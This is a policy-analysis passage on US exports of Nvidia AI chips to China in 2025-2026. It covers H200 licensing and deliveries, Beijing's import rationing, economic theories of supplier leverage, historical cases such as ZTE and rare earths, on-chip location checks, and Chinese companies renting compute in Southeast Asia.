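Reports differ on how many H200s each buyer was allowed. Bloomberg reported a limit of 75,000 in March, and coverage of the May approvals repeated it. The Financial Times reported 100,000 in August, and James (2026) gives the same figure in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* found no record that the limit had changed. The committee's figures don't settle which limit is right, because Tencent's 150,000 is above both. Tencent may have held more than one licence, or some of its chips may have been AMD's.

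By mid-July Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Kessler of BIS told Congress the same week that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each and that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips in Hong Kong. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and 600,000 more chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

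| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders for the H200, by January 2026 | more than 2 million | The Standard |
| Requests to BIS for Nvidia and AMD chips, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| BIS approvals in the same period | 879,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Beijing's conditional approvals, January 2026 | more than 400,000 | TRT World |
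| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | about 20,000 | The Next Web |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | Financial Express |

Nvidia's accounts give a rough check on these numbers. Reuters reported a Chinese price of about $27,000 for an H200. If all $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October came from H200s at that price, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them, roughly a tenth of what BIS had approved. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia has reported far less licensed revenue from China than that, so it probably had not yet sold most of them. The Financial Times had estimated in August that Nvidia held 500,000 H200s made mainly for China, and many of the chips in Hong Kong may have come from that stock.

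On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, which may be enough to explain the halt. But Nvidia was also under political pressure in Washington, because Huang had resigned five days earlier over an affair with a Chinese executive whom US officials link to a spy agency. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

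### How Beijing limits purchases

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, is the main gatekeeper. It reviews orders for H200 servers case by case, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Officials have also told companies to buy the chips only when necessary. Case-by-case approval lets the ministry raise or lower the number of imports without announcing a policy. It can let more H200s in if Huawei's production slips, or stop approving them if Huawei's Ascend chips start to pile up.

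Chinese officials have also discussed requiring companies to buy a set proportion of domestic chips with each H200 order, but neither the proportion nor a final decision is public. If ByteDance, for example, had to buy one Huawei Ascend for each H200, Huawei's total sales would not rise while Ascends are scarce, because someone else would have bought those chips. But Huawei would gain a demanding customer whose engineers find faults and write fast kernels. Supporters of American sales hope to keep such customers away from Huawei, whereas this rule would tie H200 sales to Huawei purchases. The buyer would also have to port its software to Ascend, which would remove most of its lock-in to Nvidia.

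State-funded data centres face the strictest rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had ordered new ones to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The rule gives Chinese chip makers a group of customers that Nvidia can't win back with a better product. Private companies such as ByteDance can still apply for H200s for their own data centres.

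Chinese companies can own H200s in Hong Kong without formally importing them, because the territory lies outside the mainland's customs border, and their engineers can use the chips over a network from the mainland. But they can buy only a limited number this way, because Hong Kong's data centres have only about 581 megawatts of capacity. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need some 750 megawatts before cooling. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that companies needed the chips but struggled to find a way to use them in Hong Kong, and hoped that Beijing would gradually relax its control.

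### What the companies wanted and what the state wanted

Chinese companies and the Chinese government responded differently to the offer of American chips. Companies ordered very large numbers, but the government admitted only a few and held back the rest to protect domestic chip makers. Lutnick described this motive in May 2026, when he said Beijing wanted to keep companies' investment focused on its own industry. In June, Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres.

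A company choosing between Nvidia and Ascend weighs only its own costs and risks, while the state also counts the benefit to everyone else. A laboratory that moves to Ascend reports faults and improves software that other Chinese companies then use, without being paid for it. For the invented mid-sized laboratory in the earlier example, switching at a 30 percent chance of a cut-off is worth $60 million but porting costs $80 million, so it stays with Nvidia. If its move were worth another $30 million to other Chinese companies, the total benefit would be $90 million and the state would want it to switch.

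A cut-off of Nvidia chips would also hurt China more than any one company expects. A company that has ported its software to Huawei's Ascend chips can plan to switch if Nvidia's supply stops, but if every company does this at once, Huawei won't have enough chips. The state therefore has a reason to make companies buy domestic chips early, which encourages factories to expand before a cut-off.

As long as Huawei sells every Ascend chip it finishes, Beijing's rationing of H200s leaves China with less compute and gives Huawei no extra sales. Beijing's willingness to accept that loss is evidence that it takes self-sufficiency seriously. The loss was probably smaller than the order book suggests, though, because some companies could rent American chips abroad and IDC's count shows other Nvidia chips still reaching Chinese customers in large numbers in early 2026. Beijing can be stricter about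 H200s if it knows its best laboratories can use Blackwells elsewhere.

Beijing's response also depended on what Huawei could offer. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Huawei's products rivalled the H20 but lagged far behind the H200. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 but let in limited numbers of the H200. TechRepublic calls the H200 policy "managed dependency", which is a good description if it means that the state decides how much dependence to accept and revises the amount as domestic chips improve.

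### What the offers tested

The claim that Chinese money would support American firms held up poorly, because Beijing could stop the money at any time. Nvidia said in an August 2026 filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Shipments ended soon after the income began.

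The evidence on software is mixed. Orders for two million chips suggest that Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia after three years of controls, as Huang had said. It is unclear how much of that preference came from CUDA, because the H200 was also much better than any Huawei chip, and companies short of compute will buy nearly any good chip. The H20 is slightly more informative because Huawei had a comparable product. Companies still wanted H20s, which fits the idea that switching software is costly, but they largely gave them up within weeks when officials pressed them to, so they valued the government's goodwill more than CUDA.

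The offers didn't show whether selling American chips would deprive Huawei of business, because Chinese customers never received enough of them to displace many of Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing did behave as if Huang were right that foreign competition would hurt Chinese chip makers, which is the episode's best support for his side. ITIF's argument that the American ban had done what Beijing would otherwise have done itself also looks stronger, because Beijing imposed its own restrictions when Washington relaxed the ban.

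Threatening to withhold chips gives Washington little power over a government that is already refusing them. Beijing may have refused them partly to avoid being vulnerable to such a threat later. Chinese companies had more to lose, and Washington might have had some influence over ByteDance if Beijing had let it decide for itself.

The sales also added little compute while they lasted, because Beijing declined most of the chips. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build its own chip industry and that selling it chips would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. The year's events support his first claim, but the boost was small. The chips in Hong Kong could still provide one if the mainland admits them.

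The H20 and H200 offers were a poor test of a strategy that is supposed to work over many years. Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases within weeks of Washington's reversal. The H200 offer lasted eleven months, and customers received chips in only the last few. The H200 was already a generation old, and each sale needed a licence that Washington could withhold. Chinese companies had little reason to rebuild their computing plans around such an offer, so the poor result does not prove that they would refuse a steady supply of good American chips.

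The US came closest to a steady offer before October 2022, and Beijing did little then to stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. Supporters of selling can fairly say that the later controls made Beijing distrust the US supply. Opponents can answer that Beijing allowed the purchases only because China had no good substitute, and that it would have started to restrict Nvidia once Huawei had one. The offers of 2025 and 2026 came after both the controls and Huawei's substitute, so China's response to them doesn't show which explanation is right.

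Washington would find it hard to make a more reliable offer now, because any president can stop licensing chips that a predecessor allowed. Congress could make the permission more durable by writing it into law, but it is moving towards stricter rules.

### Blackwell and the bills in Congress

Trump suggested in November 2026 that China could buy Blackwells "in two years or three years", when Nvidia would have something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He could approve a sale in two years, but his term ends in January 2029, before three years have passed. He also called the H200s "semi-obsolete" and said Nvidia hadn't sold many.

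Offering Blackwell to China later would repeat the H200 policy with a newer chip. Washington would withhold Nvidia's best chip and allow sales of older ones once Nvidia had released something better. The delay protects the American lead, but it also gives Huawei two or three years to catch up to Blackwell before China is offered it. If Beijing again decides whether to accept a chip based on whether Huawei can match it, a late offer is easier to refuse. On 3 December Trump said that two forthcoming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not get them (EconoTimes, *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell*, 2026).

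Huang, back in his job, told lawmakers in writing on 1 December that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry. Two days later he appeared before a Senate committee, at a time when two export-control bills had bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwells to China for at least 18 months, and its sponsors have brought it into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill.

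The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips and report any diversion. It may be added to the defence bill, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia already offers location checks as optional software but opposes making them compulsory. American officials see the requirement as a way to catch smugglers. It would also give the Chinese regulator much better grounds for the complaint it made about the H20 in 2025, when tracking was only a proposal. Beijing could use the requirement to reject the next American chip.

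## When dependence on a supplier gives that supplier power

American officials who want Chinese developers to depend on American chips assume that the supplier of something valuable gains power over the buyer. In his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, the economist Albert Hirschman worked out when this is true. His main example was Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in the 1930s. By the end of that decade Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, and Bulgaria had nowhere else to sell most of them.

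Hirschman described two ways in which trade creates power. Through the supply effect, imports strengthen the country that receives them. Through the influence effect, a country gains power over any partner that would suffer if their trade stopped. When Nvidia sells H200s to Alibaba, China benefits from the supply effect and the United States from the influence effect, and much of the dispute over chip sales is about which effect is larger. Hirschman thought influence depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment to losing that trade would be, and how many people there had a stake in continuing it.

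In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe a stronger kind of power. Some global networks run through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Hubs last because each user wants to be where the others are, so a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from ordinary dependence, in which one country buys a good from another and has no other supplier.

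Chip sales to China mostly create ordinary dependence on a supplier. Washington does control hubs in the chip industry, above all the American tools that TSMC's factories need, and it used that control to cut off Huawei in 2020. But an H200 in a Chinese data centre can run without going through an American hub.

### The most a supplier can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the limit on a supplier's power into a formula. V is what the buyer can achieve with the supplier's product. V° is what it can achieve after losing the product and adjusting as well as it can. T is the cost to the buyer of doing what the supplier demands, in money or in political concessions. The buyer gives in only if

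V − T ≥ V°

The most a supplier can demand is therefore V − V°, which is the buyer's dependence. The hypothetical laboratory that would get 20 percent less done without Nvidia would accept any demand that did it less harm than losing that 20 percent. The economists assume that a buyer can rearrange its purchases after a cut-off but can't build a new industry in time, so V° depends on what the buyer built beforehand.

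A supplier can increase its power by offering a better product, which raises V, or by keeping the buyer's alternatives weak, which lowers V°. Sacks hoped Nvidia would take market share from Huawei, which would lower V°. The buyer's government wants to raise V°, and can do so before any threat by subsidising domestic products and restricting foreign ones. In the simplest version of the model, which covers financial services, every country stops using the dominant country's service altogether because it expects the dominant country to take all the gains anyway. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and find a weaker tendency in the same direction in a more general version. Beijing's rationing of the H200 looks like a mild case of this tendency.

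The model also suggests that a dominant country keeps more power if it can commit to using less of it, because other countries then have less reason to leave. Lutnick did the opposite when he talked on television about addiction.

Power also shrinks quickly once a buyer has some alternative. The economists stress that a supplier controlling 95 percent of a supply has much more power than one controlling 85 percent. In the kind of model they use, losing a supplier that receives a share *s* of the buyer's spending multiplies the cost of each unit of work by (1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)), where ε measures how easily the buyer can substitute one product for another. If ε is 3, for illustration, losing a supplier with a 95 percent share makes work about 4.5 times as expensive. The figure is 2.6 for an 85 percent share and 1.2 for a 34 percent share. Huang puts Nvidia's share in China before the controls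 at 95 percent, and IDC put it at 34 percent of chips in the first half of 2026. The calculation understates what a cut-off would cost China today, because it assumes buyers can get as many domestic chips as they want at the current price. Even so, a supplier loses most of its power while its market share still looks dominant.

For a threat to work, the buyer must lack a good substitute and hold only small stocks. It must also believe that the supplier will carry out the threat if the buyer refuses and keep supplying if the buyer agrees. And the supplier must ask for something the buyer can give at a loss smaller than V − V°.

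### ZTE in 2018

The American case against ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, met all these conditions. ZTE had sold equipment containing American parts to Iran in breach of US sanctions. In a 2017 settlement it accepted heavy fines and a seven-year ban on buying American goods, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018 because ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees responsible, when it had paid them bonuses.

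The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to a law firm's note, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). In early May, ZTE said it had stopped its main operations, RCR Wireless reported. ZTE settled in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) lists the terms: a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million held in escrow, a new board and senior managers, and a compliance team that answers to BIS for ten years. BIS also held a new, suspended ban that it could activate during those ten years.

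ZTE gave in quickly because it couldn't make anything without a constant supply of American parts, and because Washington was asking for things a company can deliver rather than a change in Chinese government policy. Even so, Washington gave up some of its advantage for diplomatic reasons. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, said Trump had lifted the ban as a goodwill gesture to Xi Jinping, according to Firstpost.

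Chinese leaders concluded, as the model predicts, that China should rely less on foreign technology. Five days after the order, Xi called technology an "important instrument of the state" in a speech, and he then called for self-reliance while touring high-tech companies, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that the ZTE ban showed that China needed core technologies it could control, as DigiChina's *China’s Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI’s Core* (2018) reports. Beijing Review, a state magazine, compared building products on someone else's technology to planting vegetables in someone else's garden.

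Xi had been making this argument for at least two years, so the ZTE ban didn't create the policy. Axios' *U.S. smackdown of ZTE proves Xi's point* (2018) noted that the ban had propaganda value for Beijing. The ban probably did more to persuade Chinese companies, which had seen a large competitor close within weeks. Baidu and Alibaba both announced plans for their own AI chips in the second half of 2018. But the leading Chinese designers of AI chips all used TSMC to make them, and Huawei learned in 2020 that Washington could cut off that supplier too.

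Hirschman later thought that his 1945 book had missed this kind of reaction. In *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay from the 1970s, he criticised the book for treating dependence as if it would last. The weaker partner gives the relationship far more attention than the stronger one does, and works harder to get out of it.

### Rare earths in 2025

China used the same kind of power against the United States in 2025. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April, Beijing responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several of them. Some Western manufacturers ran short within weeks, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for several days in May.

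BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List. Soon after, in October, Beijing announced a second set of controls, which extended to foreign products containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in which each side suspended its newest measure for a year. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports to American users, according to the White House fact sheet that Fortune (2025) describes.

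China kept its licensing system, so those licences did not effectively remove the April controls, although the White House presented them that way. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* points out that Washington stopped saying China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" the controls after Trump and Xi met again in May 2026. The suspension of the October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026, and that summer Beijing still had not told buyers what would follow. Skillings, a mining trade publication, observed that this uncertainty itself gave Beijing leverage.

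Magnets are a better tool for coercion than chips because factories use them up. Every new car needs magnets, and a manufacturer with a few weeks' stock has to stop production when it runs out. American buyers had no quick substitute. Beijing had shown that it would restrict supply, and it wanted things Washington could easily grant, such as lower tariffs and looser export controls.

If the analysts who spoke to Gordon are right, one of those concessions was the return of H20 sales. Beijing's hold over magnets probably got Washington to relax this policy. Supporters of chip sales could instead credit American leverage, since Washington offered chips and wanted magnets in return, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20 within weeks, so it can't have valued the chip much.

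The economists Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard, following Hirschman, have tried to measure this kind of power with trade data. They find that China has unusually large influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette 2025). Clayton and colleagues trace nearly all of China's power to manufacturing and much of America's to finance.

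The United States responded to the rare earth controls much as China had responded to the ZTE ban. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Washington is also working with Malaysia to support a plant there where the Australian company Lynas produces dysprosium and terbium, two of the scarcest metals, according to Caixin Global (2025). These sources are small next to China's output, but if Clayton and colleagues are right, the first few percent of alternative supply reduce a supplier's power the most.

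### What a cut-off does to chips already sold

CNAS compares Nvidia to a company that makes generators rather than a power company, because it cannot disconnect its customers. CNAS also expects Chinese developers to run their own software on American hardware and to combine that hardware with domestic chips as those improve, much as the owner of a generator can add other generators.

Suppose a Chinese company already owns K units of compute, can get D more from Chinese suppliers and would like to buy G from the United States. With American supply it has K + D + G, and after a cut-off it still has K + D. A bank that loses SWIFT, by contrast, gets no further use from the messages it has already sent. An American cut-off would therefore threaten only new chips, and the chips Nvidia has already delivered make that threat easier to bear.

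Chips wear out and become outdated, so a cut-off also stops owners from replacing them. If 600,000 American chips, the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, lost 20 percent of their capacity each year, their owners would need the equivalent of 120,000 new chips a year to maintain that capacity. The 20 percent rate is illustrative and close to the rate at which cloud companies write off their servers. Breakdowns alone would probably reduce capacity by less.

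| | Supply continues at 600,000 a year | Cut-off, nothing replaced | Cut-off, 120,000 a year replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| After one year | 1,080,000 | 480,000 | 600,000 |
| After two years | 1,464,000 | 384,000 | 600,000 |
| After three years | 1,771,000 | 307,000 | 600,000 |

If an Ascend has 60 percent of an American chip's performance, Huawei would have to supply about 200,000 Ascends a year to replace the lost capacity. That is about 14 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends a year, the maximum Kessler gave Congress for 2025, replacement would take all of them. Either way, other Chinese customers would lose those chips, because Huawei already sells everything it makes.

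The more chips China bought, the more it would have to replace after a cut-off. Replacing the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario at the same rate would take the equivalent of 600,000 H200s a year, more than two thirds of Huawei's estimated output. This replacement burden is the best argument that chip sales create dependence. But three years after a cut-off, those three million chips would still do half their original work, which gives China time to build more factories.

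The table also shows that a cut-off does harm mainly by preventing growth. After three years, the company that kept buying has nearly three times as much compute as the one that only replaced its losses. Washington can make that threat only if it supplies the chips first. CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026) cites an estimate that China could buy twice as much compute as it can make at home if H200 sales went ahead. The sales would then triple the compute China adds each year, and a later cut-off would remove two thirds of that larger amount.

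### Whether Washington could use the threat

China still lacks a good substitute for American chips in training. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Liang of DeepSeek has said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek failed to train on Ascend chips in 2025. Meituan's success suggests that the gap is narrowing for companies willing to spend heavily, though domestic chips will probably remain scarce until late in the decade. Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad as long as the law allows it.

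CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges that China has enough chips to match leading American training runs, which use about 100,000 chips, and possibly enough for runs several times larger, but that a single leading run could need millions by 2030 if current trends continue. A cut-off would therefore do little harm in the first year and much more by the third or fourth. Threats with such delayed effects rarely work well, because the target has time to build substitutes and the government making the threat may change its mind or lose an election.

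Washington could cut off chip sales to China at little cost, because Nvidia can sell its chips to other customers. The backlog of orders that weakens the argument about money therefore makes a threatened cut-off more believable. But Beijing can respond by restricting rare earth exports, and Washington reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip after about three months.

Beijing also has little reason to believe that giving in would keep chip sales going. Washington restricts the sales because it worries about China's AI progress, and no trade concession would remove that worry. The bills in Congress would tighten the rules whatever Beijing did.

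It is also hard to think of a demand that is both important and possible to meet. Beijing would not give up its domestic chip programme or its claim to Taiwan in return for H200s. If it wanted the chips, it might make smaller concessions, such as granting export licences for magnets. A promise to keep the chips away from the Chinese military would matter more to Washington, but Janet Egan of CNAS calls preventing military use "virtually impossible", so Washington couldn't tell whether Beijing had kept it.

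Washington could put pressure on companies instead, as it did with ZTE. In a related paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare coercing firms with coercing their government and find advantages in each. ByteDance or Tencent might accept inspections in return for a reliable supply of chips. But China's National Development and Reform Commission now decides which H200 orders may proceed, so the companies can't make such a bargain without its approval.

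Neither the critics' account nor Lutnick's quite fits these results. Chinese companies do depend on American chips, and a long cut-off would slow them, but Washington has difficulty turning that dependence into a concession. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing as benefiting from access to American chips while it builds its own.

### What Beijing can withhold from Nvidia

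Hirschman's point about people with a stake in trade also applies to sellers. A company that earns money in China, or hopes to, will lobby its own government to keep the trade open. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By August, Trump had told reporters how he and Huang bargained over the price of the H20 licence.

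Beijing can hurt Nvidia by refusing to let Chinese companies buy its chips, as it has with most H200s. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (June 2026) concluded from those refusals that American firms would no longer dominate China's chip market. Beijing can also open investigations. In September 2025 China's market regulator said it had preliminary findings that Nvidia had broken antitrust law over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Six weeks later the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain as part of the truce. Opening the investigations had given China something to trade away while requiring almost no sacrifice.

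It is uncertain how much power this gives Beijing. Nvidia now earns so little from licensed chips for China that Beijing has little left to take away, and Nvidia's lobbying seems to depend on what it might earn there. Washington imposed the controls even though a quarter of Nvidia's revenue came from China at the time. The company's lobbying may have helped to loosen them in 2025, but Washington also needed magnets from China, and it's hard to separate the two causes.

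Beijing can benefit from Nvidia's lobbying without threatening the company, because both want looser American rules, though for different reasons. Nvidia also opposes compulsory location checks, which Beijing dislikes.

### Chips from Taiwan and the risk of war

Thompson applies the same logic to military force, arguing that reliance on TSMC discourages an attack on Taiwan. TSMC's factories are about 180 kilometres from the Chinese coast, and a war would probably destroy or close them. If the United States depends on those factories and China doesn't, losing them would hurt the United States more than China, which could make an attack more tempting.

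The participants in ChinaTalk's discussion gave this argument little weight. Heim accepted it "on the margin". Schneider guessed that AI chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's considerations, behind such things as the reliability of the army, politics in Taipei and the likelihood that the United States and Japan would fight. He also thought that Beijing would work around a chip shortage, as Chinese companies already have, and that starting a war over one would be a bizarre choice.

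AI chips account for little of China's reliance on Taiwan. Heim pointed out that almost all Chinese companies can still order other kinds of chip from TSMC. That trade gives Beijing a reason to avoid a war whether or not Nvidia sells the H200. H200 sales add little to that reason, because Nvidia has delivered few of the chips and Chinese companies could keep using the ones they have during a war.

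Chip sales could even weaken deterrence. Schneider suggested that a large American lead in AI might deter Beijing by making a war look unwinnable, and sales could narrow that lead. That argument is speculative too, because nobody knows how much AI would change a battle over Taiwan. Thompson is right that American policy affects what Beijing stands to lose, but AI chip sales are a very small part of that.

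### Control after the sale

If sold chips give the seller no power, the seller could try to keep some control over them. The Chip Security Act's location checks would be a modest start. In one common design, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key locked inside, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and an owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. The check could catch a chip that a Malaysian buyer had secretly shipped to Beijing, but not one moved from Hong Kong to Shenzhen.

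A location check tells the seller where a chip is but doesn't let anyone switch it off, so it gives Washington what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon but not a chokepoint. To control the chip, the seller would need a licence that expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes proposals for small circuits that count down an allowance of computation and stop the chip unless the owner gets a new licence. About 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The buyer would then rely on the seller much as a customer relies on a power company, and a cut-off would affect the K units the buyer already has.

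No working prototype of these controls exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the companies had started in 2026, the controls would have been in wide use between about 2031 and 2034, by which time China may have far more chips of its own. The H100 already has counters that track how much it computes, and the seller could adapt them sooner. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

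Beijing is unlikely to accept chips that Washington can switch off, given how its internet regulator treated the H20 when location checks were only a proposal. By Clayton and colleagues' reasoning, a buyer that expects coercion should refuse such a product in advance unless it is far better than the alternatives. Blackwell might be good enough to tempt Chinese companies, though their government was not won over by the H200.

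Chinese companies accept this kind of control when they rent chips, because the data centre's owner can end the service. For that reason, CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that Washington was giving up leverage by letting Nvidia sell the H20.

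## Renting computing power abroad instead of buying chips

Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries when they could not import them. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia servers and sells time on them to a Chinese customer. The customer's engineers log in from Beijing or Hangzhou, load their code and data, and download the results. No chip enters China, so Beijing's import approvals don't apply, and for several years Washington's export rules didn't seem to apply either.

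### How the route opened

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not specify whether this covered chips that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one. BIS had also advised companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia, but BIS never enforced it.

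Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, despite their fairly small economies. Chinese internet companies went there to serve the region's online shoppers and to get around the American ban, according to a data-centre expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Governments in the region encouraged data-centre construction. Malaysia has announced 61 data-centre projects since 2023, which could eventually draw 8.35 gigawatts, according to Business Today's *US China chip war escalates*. That is about 14 times the capacity of Hong Kong's data centres, where Chinese companies have struggled to find room for their H200s.

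### How much Chinese companies rent

No government publishes figures on this trade. The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Before the November 2026 rule, the IFP forecast that overseas rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

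IFP also estimates that the Singapore company Megaspeed has been renting about 86,000 GPUs to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, renting that many chips around the clock would cost about $1.5 billion a year. A Chinese government research institute expected the Southeast Asian market for such services, including sales to customers outside China, to exceed $10 billion in 2026.

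Nvidia earns its money when the data centre buys the chips, before customers rent the computing power. The best available clue to what the trade is worth to American firms is therefore Jefferies' forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is 10 to 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the October quarter's rate. A UBS analyst puts up to 10 percent of revenue at risk from export controls, according to the German investor article *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*.

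Jefferies' figure may include chips that would have served local customers and now need a licence, so it probably overstates Chinese demand. But even if only a quarter of Jefferies' lower figure came from Chinese customers, they would account for $11 billion of chip purchases. That is more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China, which were $2.4 billion in the October quarter, an annual rate of $9.6 billion. Nvidia says its backlog will cover the loss.

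Smugglers also take chips into China itself. Jefferies thinks as many as 240,000 Nvidia AI chips may have gone there since 2024. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate from trade statistics that at least $11 billion worth moved in 2026. The customs category they use also includes ordinary servers, so they infer from the high average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a server that many were AI machines. The US Treasury is examining whether chips reached China illegally through Megaspeed. Bessent has said four government agencies wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department did not act. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and as of mid-November no authority had established a violation.

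### What renting changes

Selling a chip gives the buyer a generator, in the comparison CNAS uses, while renting one out is closer to supplying electricity.

| | Chips sold to a Chinese company | Chips rented in a third country | Chips rented in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch them off | Only the Chinese owner | The data centre's owner, whom Washington can pressure | The data centre's owner, who is subject to US law |
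| Who can see how customers use them | Only the Chinese owner | The data centre's owner, in part | The data centre's owner, in part, and US investigators with a court order |
| Where the hardware stays | China | The third country | The United States |
| Who earns the income | Nvidia, once, and the US government through its 25 percent tariff on the H200 | Nvidia from the chip and a foreign company from the rent | Nvidia from the chip and usually an American company from the rent |
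| What a cut-off removes | Future chips | All the rented capacity | All the rented capacity |

Suppose a laboratory has Huawei hardware equivalent to 30,000 American chips and also uses 20,000 American chips. If it bought the American chips, it still has the equivalent of 50,000 on the first day of a cut-off. A year later it has 46,000, if it loses 20 percent of the American chips, as assumed earlier, and keeps the Huawei hardware up to strength. If it rented the American chips, it drops to 30,000 as soon as their owner closes its account. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues, the rental cut-off immediately lowers V° by 20,000 chips, which the laboratory would have to replace in a market where Huawei has none to spare.

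CNAS made this case for renting in 2025. A customer who rents chips depends on the supplier for as long as the rental lasts, and the supplier can revoke access without waiting for the chips to wear out. The supplier can also expel a single customer, such as a laboratory that works for the Chinese military, and keep serving the rest. BIS has little idea who uses chips inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that buyers there can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits.

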